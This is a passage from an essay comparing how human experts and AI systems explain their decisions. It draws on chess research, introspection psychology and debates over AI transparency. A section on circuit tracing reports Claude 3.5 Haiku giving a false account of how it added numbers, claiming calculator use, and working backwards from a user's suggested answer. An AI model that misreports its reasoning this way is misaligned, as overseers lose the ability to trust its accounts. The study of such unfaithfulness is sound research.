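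Dhami's later article *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* reports that a simple rule also predicted decisions in two real courts better than a more complex model. The judges seemed to follow earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Leiser and Schatzberg's *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (2008) compared the two kinds of model on 639 traffic cases and did not find the same advantage for the simple rule.

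More general objections apply to comparing stated and fitted weights. An expert who calls a cue important may mean that an extreme value would decide the case, while the fitted weight depends on how much the cue varied in the cases studied. When cues are correlated, as an offender's age and number of convictions usually are, different ways of calculating the weights can rank the cues differently. Experts may also list everything they looked at, including cues that made no difference, or describe the rule they think they ought to follow.

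People also seem to have more insight than their stated weights suggest. Dhami and Mumpower describe experiments in which participants were quite successful at picking out their own fitted weights from several sets. A person may be able to recognise a description of how they judge without being able to produce one.

Hammond, who introduced regression models of clinicians in 1955, later regretted relying on them so heavily. The theory did not require the model to be a weighted sum. A neural network can replace the weighted sum if the aim is only to predict what an expert will do.

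### Networks that imitate chess players

Chess suits this approach because a keen online player may leave a record of thousands of games, which contain far more decisions than a magistrate would make for a researcher. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, nine networks similar to Leela's but trained to predict human moves instead of to win. Each network learned from Lichess games between players in one of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. Without tree search, the networks predicted just over half of the moves chosen by players at their own level. Stockfish's and Leela's preferred moves matched the human choices less often.

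Maia-2, from 2024, is a single network that takes the players' ratings as input, so it can imitate many levels of skill. To make versions that imitate one person, the Maia researchers continued training their networks on that player's games, which raised the accuracy for that player by a few percentage points. Maia4All, from 2025, adapts to a new player from far fewer games. The team also trained a network to recognise players by their style. Given 100 labelled games per player, it picked the right player out of thousands 98% of the time.

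Predicting half of a chess player's moves is impressive when a typical position has about 30 legal moves, though many of those are obviously bad. It is hard to say how much better a perfect model of the player would do, because nobody knows how often players would repeat their own moves. Unlike magistrates and clinicians, who can judge the same case twice, players rarely reach the same middlegame position again.

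Goldberg's models of clinicians had 11 weights each, which anyone could read, but a network that imitates a chess player has millions and is about as opaque as Leela. It may predict that a player will launch an attack without giving a trainer any idea of what the player sees in it. The network that recognises players by their style doesn't describe that style either. Under the earlier definition, such a network is too complex to count as an explanation of the player, however well it predicts.

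An opaque model of an expert can still be useful, because a researcher can experiment on it. Suppose a network trained on Gukesh's games predicted the dubious plan he chose in the twelfth game of his 2026 title match against Sindarov. A researcher could move one pawn, check whether the network still predicted that plan, and repeat the test with a hundred other changes. Doing this with Gukesh himself wouldn't be practical.

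The experiments would show which features of the position the network responds to, but Gukesh may have responded to others. Hoffman's warning about two equations that give the same answers applies equally to a network and a grandmaster, and the network would not even match all of his moves.

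## What players and language models say about their own decisions

A self-report is what a person or a language model says about the reasons for its own decision, such as a world chess champion's answer when a reporter asks about a move. It is much easier to get than the thousands of games needed to fit a model of a player, and it is about the specific move in question. But two world champions have said they couldn't always explain their moves.

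Magnus Carlsen, world chess champion from 2013 to 2023, told Business Insider during his reign that he chooses moves partly subconsciously: "suddenly I make a move and I don't know why I did it" (*Chess champion Magnus Carlsen told us how he decides*). Viswanathan Anand, who won the title five times, said of his play around 1991, "I often couldn't explain what it is I was going to do," although he very often found the right move (Conversations with Tyler, 2023).

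Carlsen added that when he plays a bad move, he immediately sees why it is bad. He could know this without knowing what made him play the move.

Anand could also be specific. In the same interview, he went through a 2013 game against Levon Aronian in which he spent 25 minutes on a move. He couldn't remember what he was supposed to play. Then an image of his knight on the square d3 flashed into his head. He looked at several moves that might get it there, found something wrong with each, and arrived at bishop to c5 by elimination.

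This is a contrastive explanation, because it gives the alternatives and Anand's reasons for rejecting them. But it doesn't explain why he thought of a knight on d3, the idea that started the search. He was speaking ten years after the game, so he may have mixed what he thought at the board with what he worked out later.

### Looking for a shorter mate

Researchers can sometimes check what players say about their thinking. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes experiments that gave expert players a position with two forced checkmates. One is a five-move "smothered mate", a pattern every good player knows, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other is less familiar but takes only three moves.

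The players had to find the shortest mate and speak aloud as they worked. All of them quickly found the smothered mate and then said they were looking for a shorter one. Those who failed to find the shorter mate, which took three moves, saw the position again with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the three-move mate still did.

| Players | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
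|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |

Weaker players tried only the position without the smothered mate, and 63% of those rated about 600 points below the International Masters found the three-move mate. The familiar smothered mate had therefore lowered the International Masters' performance to roughly that of players they would almost never lose to.

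Moving one piece changed the result, so the familiar five-move mate had stopped these players from finding the shorter one. Jenner and colleagues reasoned similarly when they altered one piece in a puzzle to see what Leela's network depended on. A player who announced the five-move mate would probably have explained that there was no shorter mate.

Bilalić and colleagues tracked the eyes of two new groups of Candidate Masters to see what the players were doing while they searched. Everyone found the shorter mate when it was the only one in the position, but nobody found it when the position also contained the smothered mate. The players who were shown both mates said they had looked for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter one. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the first idea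 had directed the players' attention towards whatever fitted it, without their noticing.

The players had no reason to lie, and they probably intended to find a shorter mate. Their statement fairly described that goal, but it was a poor account of how they searched.

Eye movements can be misleading too. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) asked 17 experts and 17 ordinary club players to choose the best move in several positions. In one position, a familiar-looking attack in the corner was good but not best. Eight players in each group chose it, and their eyes stayed on that corner throughout. The nine experts who found a better move gradually looked away, but made many short visits to the corner. Some were working out how a knight from elsewhere could join the attack. A player who keeps looking at a region may be thinking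 about something new, so Sheridan and Reingold recommend counting visits to a region as well as measuring the time spent looking at it.

Sheridan and Reingold also interviewed the players afterwards. The nine experts said they had ruled out checkmate in the corner and then looked at the rest of the board, which matches their eye movements. In other positions, where the familiar move was a blunder, no expert chose it. Players seem to get stuck mainly when their first idea is good enough to keep, which is also when their reports of having searched elsewhere are least reliable.

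### Plausible reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had any effect when the interviewers asked about it directly.

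They also retell an experiment from 1931 by Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord moving, as if by accident, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some participants a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said the twirling weight had helped them and the moving cord had not.

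One participant, a psychology professor, recalled picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he may well have had this image and that it may even have helped, but they argue that it was a product of his thinking rather than the process that solved the problem. The same could be true of Anand's image of a knight on d3.

A third study shows how hard it is to prove that a single report is wrong. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. On average, learning such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers (here the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". If 20 students out of 100 named Tide after learning the pair, about 10 of them would have named it anyway, so the reason about their mother could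 be correct for half of the 20. The experiment shows that the word pairs influenced the group, but not which students they influenced. In the stocking study, by contrast, a shopper who praised the knit of one of four identical pairs of stockings must have been wrong about the reason.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a decision by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it. They base this judgment on general ideas that they share with everyone around them, so they are giving a global explanation of a single decision. The general ideas are often true, but the explanation is wrong when something else caused that decision.

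### Can an outsider guess as well?

If this is correct, someone who wasn't there should be able to explain a decision about as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor. They varied five facts, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Readers rated her on four qualities and then said how much each fact had affected each rating. Nisbett and Bellows measured the real effects by comparing the ratings of groups who had read different versions. Other people, who had not read any application, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

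| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer with a general description of the situation.

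The low correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Each one compares only five facts, so a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The close agreement between readers and observers is stronger evidence, because it appeared for all four ratings. But these results are averages over many readers, so they would not show whether a particular reader reacted unusually to the coffee and correctly said so.

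Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people can never report accurately.

They expect experts to do better wherever a profession teaches explicit rules, because an expert can repeat the rule. This may be why clinicians' stated weights agree at least partly with the ones researchers fit to their judgments. Chess has many rules of this kind, such as putting rooks on open files. If Gukesh explained a rook move that way, he could well be right, but his trainer could have given the same reason without asking him. To find out whether Gukesh knows more than his trainer about why he made the move, the trainer would have to write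 down a guess before hearing his explanation. Someone would then have to change the position in ways that make the two explanations predict different moves, and see which one Gukesh plays.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided having to find the real cause of a choice by asking people to explain choices they hadn't made. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, a researcher sat across a table from each participant and held up photographs of two women whom an independent group had judged equally attractive. The participant chose the one they found more attractive. In some trials, the researcher secretly swapped the photographs and asked the participant to explain the choice while looking at the woman they had rejected.

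Participants often failed to notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing her. The British Psychological Society (BPS) reports that these reasons did not differ from those for real choices in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants hadn't noticed the swap, rather than being too polite to mention it. In a later version with tastes and smells, people detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

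A reason that fits only the rejected woman can't have produced the choice. The experiment shows that a listener can't tell real reasons from invented ones by how sincere or detailed they sound, though it doesn't show that people are wrong about the choices they really made. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the effect choice blindness and present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

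It is less clear how far this extends to chess. The photographs showed equally attractive strangers, and the choice had no consequences. A grandmaster would notice if someone swapped a move on the board. But grandmasters also choose between nearly equal moves, and a player who had hesitated between two could probably have defended either.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can reliably report what is in short-term memory, meaning the information they are attending to at that moment. The best method is therefore to have people think aloud while they work on a problem. Thinking aloud changes their thinking only if the instructions make them report things they would not otherwise have attended to.

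Reports become less reliable when people answer after the task, because they have to rely on memory, which loses detail quickly. If the question is general, such as "How did you do these tasks?", they may combine fragments from several occasions or describe a method they think they used. If the question is about something they never attended to, such as the position of a pair of stockings, they can only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think this explains the inaccurate reports that Nisbett and Wilson collected.

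They also distinguish a claim from the evidence for it. A person who says "I broke the problem into smaller goals" may just be giving a likely answer, but is probably remembering if they immediately name the goals and their other behaviour fits them. By this standard, Anand's list of rejected moves is better evidence than a statement that he had calculated carefully would be, despite the ten-year delay.

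One of the best-known uses of the method was in chess, in studies that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a strong player, began in the late 1930s. He showed players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud until they chose a move. His participants included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. The transcripts show which moves the players considered, in what order, and how they returned to the same move several times to look further ahead. De Groot found that the grandmasters considered no more moves than weaker experts and didn't look much further ahead.

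A transcript of this kind is similar to the record of AlphaZero's tree search. It contains the lines a player examined and often the player's opinion of where they led. It doesn't show why the player thought of those moves and not others, which in AlphaZero depends largely on the policy, or why the final position looked good. De Groot's result suggests that grandmasters differ most from weaker players in these unreported parts of their thinking.

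Ericsson and Simon point out that people don't normally attend to where they are looking, so they have to work it out if someone asks. The experiment with the two checkmates therefore may not count against them, or against Nisbett and Wilson, who accept that people know what they are attending to. "I'm looking for a shorter mate" is also a summary of a search, and a list of the moves in it would be better evidence. If the players had named each move as they thought of it, most of the moves might well have come from the smothered mate, and a listener would have known that the players were stuck.

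### How a language model added 36 and 59

Language models can answer questions about their own decisions too, and researchers can compare the answers with what happened inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

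The computation they traced was different. One path through the network estimated the answer as roughly 92. Another path computed only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The network combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of how they add, which were in its training text. The method it uses to add, which nobody had described, developed as training gradually adjusted its weights.

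### Why a trace explains only one prompt

In a companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how the tracing works:

1. Train a replacement. A second network learns to reproduce what certain layers of the original compute, using parts called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
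2. Fit it to one prompt. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention pattern, which determines how much information each word takes from the words before it. They also add a correction at each layer for whatever the replacement gets wrong. The two now give exactly the same output.
3. Calculate the contributions. With the attention pattern fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the activity of earlier ones, so the researchers can calculate each contribution as they would for a linear model.
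4. Prune. A typical graph keeps about a tenth of the features and still accounts for about 80% of the behaviour.
5. Test. The researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In one such test, the model was completing a journal citation, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 helped it predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

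The graph explains only one prompt because the attention pattern and the corrections in step 2 come from that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve with a straight line. Near x = 3, the line 6x − 9 approximates x² well. Both equal 9 at x = 3, and at x = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the curve 9.61. But at x = 10, the line gives 51 and the curve 100. Similarly, a graph for 36 + 59 may be inaccurate for a sentence on another subject, or even for a sum in a different context.

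The replacement without its corrections would be closer to a global explanation, but it imitates the original model poorly. For a smaller research model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. Addition is unusual because the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also found some connections that hold for sums in general, but for most other subjects they found such general connections hard to understand.

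Even for one prompt, a graph can match the output and still misrepresent the mechanism, which is why step 5 matters. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to some words and not others. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. The addition case therefore shows that a model's account can differ from its computation, but not how often this happens.

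### Written reasoning

The question about 36 + 59 came after the answer. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like thinking aloud. To see whether the written steps had really led to the answer, Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples:

| Task | What the model wrote | What the trace showed |
|---|---|---|
| A problem that required the square root of 0.64 | A correct calculation | The model did calculate the root |
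| A problem that required the cosine of 23,423 | That it had used a calculator | No sign of any calculation, and the model had no calculator |
| The same cosine, with a user's suggested final answer of 4 | That the cosine was 0.8 | The model had divided 4 by 5, because its next step was to multiply by 5 |

In the last example, the model worked backwards from the answer the user suggested. The researchers confirmed this by changing the suggestion. The model's written reasoning about the cosine changed to reach whatever answer was suggested, but the model still found the correct square root. Someone without access to the network could have run this test too, but would first have had to suspect that the suggestion mattered.

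*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a more capable model may give more plausible reasons without giving more faithful ones. Faithfulness is also hard to train because there is no fixed list of correct explanations. Whether a reason is right depends on what the model would have done without it, and training keeps changing the model. The paper's method therefore takes its training signal from counterfactuals, altered versions of the input that show whether a factor matters. Models that had learned from example explanations still struggled to state factors they had correctly identified as influential.

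*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can be trained to describe its own internal mechanisms, and whether it does so better than explanation methods built from other models. This comparison is close to the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people. If another model can explain a decision just as well, the first model's correct explanation is not evidence that it has special access to its own workings.

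*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a promising result from training a model on fixed explanations while its behaviour drifted away from them. The model's descriptions matched its new behaviour better than the training explanations did. Memorising those explanations could not have produced this. But the study is about whether a model can describe what it does, which is easier than describing how it does it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could have correctly predicted that it would answer 95 and still have given the wrong account of its method.

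### How far people and models are alike

When asked about one decision, the shoppers and Claude 3.5 Haiku both wrongly gave the usual explanation for decisions of that kind. The shoppers' explanation was that the stockings they chose were better, and Claude's was that it carried the 1. This similarity doesn't show that they have the same kind of mind. Language models learn from what people write, so a model will reproduce the usual human explanation whether or not anything in it resembles human introspection.

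The evidence about individual decisions is also stronger for models. Nisbett and Wilson mostly compared groups, so they could rarely say what had influenced a particular person. Bilalić and colleagues came closer by giving the same player the same position with one piece moved, but the first attempt affected the second. Players who had already seen both mates in the original position took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, while comparable players who saw it fresh took 37. A language model can answer each changed prompt without being affected by the earlier ones.

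When de Groot's grandmasters thought aloud, their words were mainly a record of thinking that would have happened anyway. A language model, by contrast, uses each word it writes as input for the next, so its written reasoning is partly a report and partly a step in the computation. In the example with the suggested answer, the model did use the 0.8 it had written to reach 4, but it gave a false account of where the 0.8 came from. A reader can therefore learn something from written reasoning even when it isn't a faithful account of how each step arose.

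People also get little chance to improve their explanations. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of an insomniac who blames stress. A bad night seems to confirm the theory, and after a good night in a stressful week, the insomniac can decide that exhaustion must have outweighed the stress. Similarly, a chess player learns from the result of a game whether a move was good, but not whether the explanation for it was true. Researchers can, however, train a model on thousands of decisions whose causes experiments have already established.

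## Whether machines owe better explanations than people

Researchers can copy a chess network, run it again and change the numbers inside it. They can't do any of this to a grandmaster, but a grandmaster can answer questions. The table compares how far an observer can investigate AlphaZero and a world champion.

| Can someone... | AlphaZero | A world champion |
|---|---|---|
| make a copy? | Yes, though only DeepMind has the weights (anyone can copy Leela) | No |
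| repeat the decision from the same state? | Yes, with one thread and a fixed number of visits | No, because the player remembers the first attempt |
| alter the inside and see whether the move changes? | Yes, down to a single weight | Not with any precision, and not ethically |
| ask for a reason? | No, because it outputs only moves, probabilities and values | Yes, though the answer may be wrong |
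| understand the choice through shared concepts? | Partly, since probes find material and king safety but leave much unexplained | Largely, if the person asking plays chess well |

Neither is the more transparent in every row. The first three rows matter most to someone looking for the cause of a move, because they make experiments possible. The last two matter most to someone who wants a reason to think about and argue with. (Researchers can copy, repeat and alter a language model and also ask it questions, but its answers may be as unreliable as a person's.)

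### The argument for a single standard

In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that this asks more of machines than anyone asks of judges or loan officers. Their argument has four premises:

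1. Human decisions are as opaque as a neural network's.
2. People accept a human decision as properly explained when they hear reasons stated in terms of beliefs and goals.
3. Machines can supply explanations of much the same kind.
4. Decision-makers that do the same job and are equally opaque should meet the same standard of explanation.

So machines owe no more than explanations of this kind.

To support the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that people are often wrong about why they decided something. They add that courts leave much human judgment unexamined. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, because only the trial judge watched the witness speak. A sentencing judge may state how much weight each factor received, but not how their brain arrived at those weights.

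Their example for the second premise is Mary, who stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. That is a good explanation, although it leaves out what happened in her brain. A complete record of her neural activity would be a worse explanation for almost anyone who asked.

For the third, they borrow explanations of a car insurance price from a study by Binns and colleagues. One lists the driver's age, experience and night driving, with plus and minus signs to show how much each affected the predicted risk. Another is that the driver would have qualified for the cheapest price if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. Both are local explanations, and the second is also contrastive.

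The fourth premise is a claim about fairness, and Zerilli and colleagues defend it against several objections based on differences between people and machines. One is that a single program may judge millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that higher stakes call for better explanations from people and machines alike. Another is that people, unlike programs, face dismissal or prison for bad decisions. They reply that these penalties exist because people have motives for deciding badly, which machines lack.

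Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation and object only to demands for a machine's inner workings. They also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The second and third premises rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance is to predict that it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

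Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. To predict its moves, an opponent could in principle calculate the flow of electrons through its chips or trace the millions of lines of code it runs, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) describes an opponent who ranks the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expects the computer to choose one of the top four. Four moves picked at random from 30 would include the computer's move only 13% of the time.

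For Dennett, it is enough that attributing beliefs and goals to the computer makes its behaviour easier to predict, even if the computer doesn't have beliefs like a person's.

The intentional stance works less well when the engine is much stronger than the person predicting it, who may rank the moves wrongly. Even the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles matched only a quarter of its choices at first, though the researchers had picked unusual positions. It also fails when the engine blunders. Anyone who treated Leela's network as a player who wants to win would have expected it to capture on f1 and force checkmate, but without its search, the network retreated its queen to c8.

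An intentional-stance explanation of a past move can be nearly empty. "It wanted to win and judged d5 to be the best move" would fit any move AlphaZero played, with the name of the move changed. Zerilli writes that it is already a justification to say a computer moved its knight because that move ranked highest. But AlphaZero's visit counts give the same ranking without showing what was wrong with the pawn move to c6. A useful explanation has to attribute a more specific belief, such as that d5 exposes Black's king, and then it matters whether the choice depended on the king.

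### When reasons are enough

Zerilli's 2022 paper sets two conditions for an explanation that lets someone judge whether a decision was justified. The explanation must be short enough to understand, and it must predict the system's behaviour at least as well as people's stated reasons predict their own behaviour. It can be highly simplified and need not describe the system's inner workings.

He gives the example of a network that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME, the method that fits a simple model near one input, showed that the network was relying on snow in the background. A person might give a reason like "There was snow, so I concluded it was a wolf," and that reason is enough to show that the decision was bad, without anyone looking at the network's weights.

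An explanation can predict well without being faithful, however. The rule that the toy chess evaluator "follows material" probably predicts better than most people's reasons do, but it fails when White is ahead but has an exposed king. Someone who challenges a decision may have a similarly unusual case.

Zerilli can answer part of this by requiring the explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the case. If White's king stays exposed and White's material varies, the score remains −10, so the rule about material fails. This test would catch many unfaithful explanations, but not one that names a feature that always changes together with the real cause. Zerilli discusses a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. An explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, he writes, but still valuable if it predicted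 the scores accurately.

He accepts that a deeper explanation is sometimes necessary:

- The simple explanation may not predict the system's behaviour reliably.
- The system may be so simple that its output hardly counts as a decision. Its full workings are then usually easy to give anyway.
- Engineers may need to repair a fault, prevent one or improve the system.
- The stated reason may make no sense to anyone. One medical program found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. The likely explanation was that hospitals treated such patients more aggressively.

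In the asthma case, a doctor who could see every weight in the program would still have needed to know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients. So looking deeper into the machine is not always how to make sense of its reasons. Zerilli adds that some correlations have no known explanation, and that it would be rash to reject them just because they are surprising.

### Are people as opaque as machines?

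Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the first premise, that human decisions are as opaque as a network's. He accepts that people often invent reasons after the fact, but argues that giving a reason commits a person to acting on it later, so an invented reason can become true of future decisions.

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and cites a lack of work experience. If the recruiter then hires someone with equally little experience, colleagues will complain about the inconsistency. Most people want to avoid such complaints, so the recruiter will probably start to give experience more weight. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

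Peters finds support in the choice blindness experiments, in which people explained choices they hadn't made. When participants later chose between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had mistakenly defended. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement, then gave them false feedback that they had endorsed the opposite view. Many didn't notice, and their changed attitude lasted at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for it.

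A program such as LIME has no such effect on the network it explains. If it wrongly reports that the network relied on age rather than ethnicity, the network will go on using ethnicity. Peters therefore warns that human-style explanations could mislead people, who may assume that whatever gives a reason will also stick to it.

This is a good objection to the claim that people are never more transparent than machines, but it does less to explain a particular decision. As Peters says, people can't change the past. The recruiter's later consistency doesn't make inexperience the reason the first applicant lost the job. Mindshaping makes a stated reason more useful as a global explanation of how the recruiter will decide from now on, but the rejected applicant wanted a local explanation of why they were turned down.

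In the political study, people became attached to a view they had never held, which shows that the effect can also make a mistake permanent. It is unclear how strong the effect is in professional life. The priorities stated by magistrates in England and Wales barely matched those estimated from their bail decisions, though the estimates were too imprecise to be strong evidence against Peters. Peters acknowledges that he knows of no study that directly compares how well human and machine explanations predict behaviour.

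Zerilli could also answer that developers can do for a machine what colleagues do for the recruiter, by testing whether its decisions match the reasons given for them and retraining it if they don't. Peters expects that forcing a network to follow a simple explanation would sacrifice the accuracy that made it worth using. That is likely if the explanation has to cover everything the network does, but less likely if developers only want to remove one factor, such as ethnicity.

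### Does a machine always have reasons to give?

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, deny the third premise, that machines can supply the same kind of explanation as people. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 numbers, each giving the colour of one pixel. One of the features it computes might be

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³

where each x is the number for one pixel. If this feature decides whether the network reports a dog, there may be no belief that anyone could attribute to the network, such as "dogs have four legs", that would predict its outputs. Someone could fit a simple approximation and express it in words. But without knowing what the feature means, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue, nobody could check whether the words were faithful to it. They call such a system a proper black box and conclude that only an explanation of its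 design is available.

Zerilli would answer that the attributed belief doesn't have to match anything inside the network, as long as it predicts the output. People's beliefs may not match anything simple in their brains either. This works only if a good predictive account exists, and for some networks there may be none. Even for those networks, Günther and Kasirzadeh's alternative offers little to a person affected by the decision. The formula above, for example, describes the feature's design exactly but doesn't help someone understand why the network missed their dog.

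Experiments on networks have also made checking less hopeless than Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela's network away from safe play, which gave them evidence about faithfulness that comparing outputs could not provide. They could do this because researchers can alter a network, so the third row of the table seems a better reason to expect more from machines than the fourth row is to expect less.

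### Does equal opacity justify equal treatment?

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is against the fourth premise. They use the 2018 Lion Air crash, in which a Boeing 737 Max 8 went down and 189 people died. A faulty sensor had given a control program a false reading, and the program pushed the aircraft's nose down. From the intentional stance, the program "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly on that belief. That explanation leaves out the fact investigators most needed to know, that the design allowed one faulty sensor to cause a disaster.

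Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than a brain's, and are therefore more responsible for what the program does. That gives people a reason to demand better explanations from programs by default. Other considerations may outweigh this reason, for instance if a strict rule would keep a powerful but opaque program out of medicine. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing it, that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. Even if a scanner could show why a champion chose a move, the champion could reasonably refuse to be scanned.

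The crash is a clear case for explaining a design, but Zerilli can accept it because his later paper makes an exception for malfunctions. Investigators who look inside an aircraft's software also aren't obviously applying a double standard, since after a crash they may also ask whether a pilot was tired or ill, as well as what the pilot was trying to do. Günther and Kasirzadeh themselves make a similar point about a person whose neurological disorder causes involuntary swearing, which the disorder explains better than any intention does.

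Their point about responsibility is harder to answer. If a bank can easily find out why its program rejected a customer, the fact that a loan officer couldn't do the same is a poor excuse for not looking. Zerilli and colleagues agree that transparency is desirable, and worry mainly about giving up accuracy to get it. The two sides are fairly close when a deeper explanation takes little effort. They disagree more about a network like AlphaZero's, where researchers might need months to explain one move and could still fail.

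In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but denies that this makes them equally safe to rely on. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Two systems may therefore give equally plausible reasons even though the processes behind them carry very different risks.

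Hill's extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because it was told to make them. Hill writes that, however opaque people are, nothing in their hidden processes would lead them to do that. His more ordinary worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. He concludes that there is no double standard, because a group of people whose hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable as AI's would owe the same extra transparency.

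Research on chess networks gives Hill some support. Leela's network "forgot" the solutions to some puzzles in its last layers. A trainer used to human mistakes would not expect this, because a grandmaster who had seen a forced checkmate would play it. Separate training runs of AlphaZero also led it to favor different moves in the same opening. But people vary too, and the simple rules that best predicted the magistrates' decisions relied on different cues for different magistrates.

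Zerilli and colleagues could accept that a new kind of decision-maker needs more checking and still deny that it owes each person a deeper explanation. They recommend regular independent reviews of performance where the stakes are high, for both people and machines. Such reviews may well be better than explanations at finding dangerous behaviour, especially since Hill himself fears that plausible explanations could hide it. But a review can only test situations that somebody thought to include. If the danger is a rare failure that no test has triggered, understanding the mechanism may be the only way to find it in advance. That mainly requires a global explanation that engineers and regulators can use, which a letter to one customer would not provide.

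### Why people think they understand a judge

People may demand more from machines simply because they overestimate how well they understand other people. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested this with online participants in the United States. Three experiments, with about 400 people each, concerned a judge or an algorithm assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter or an algorithm reviewing video interviews, and a radiologist or an algorithm looking for osteoarthritis in scans.

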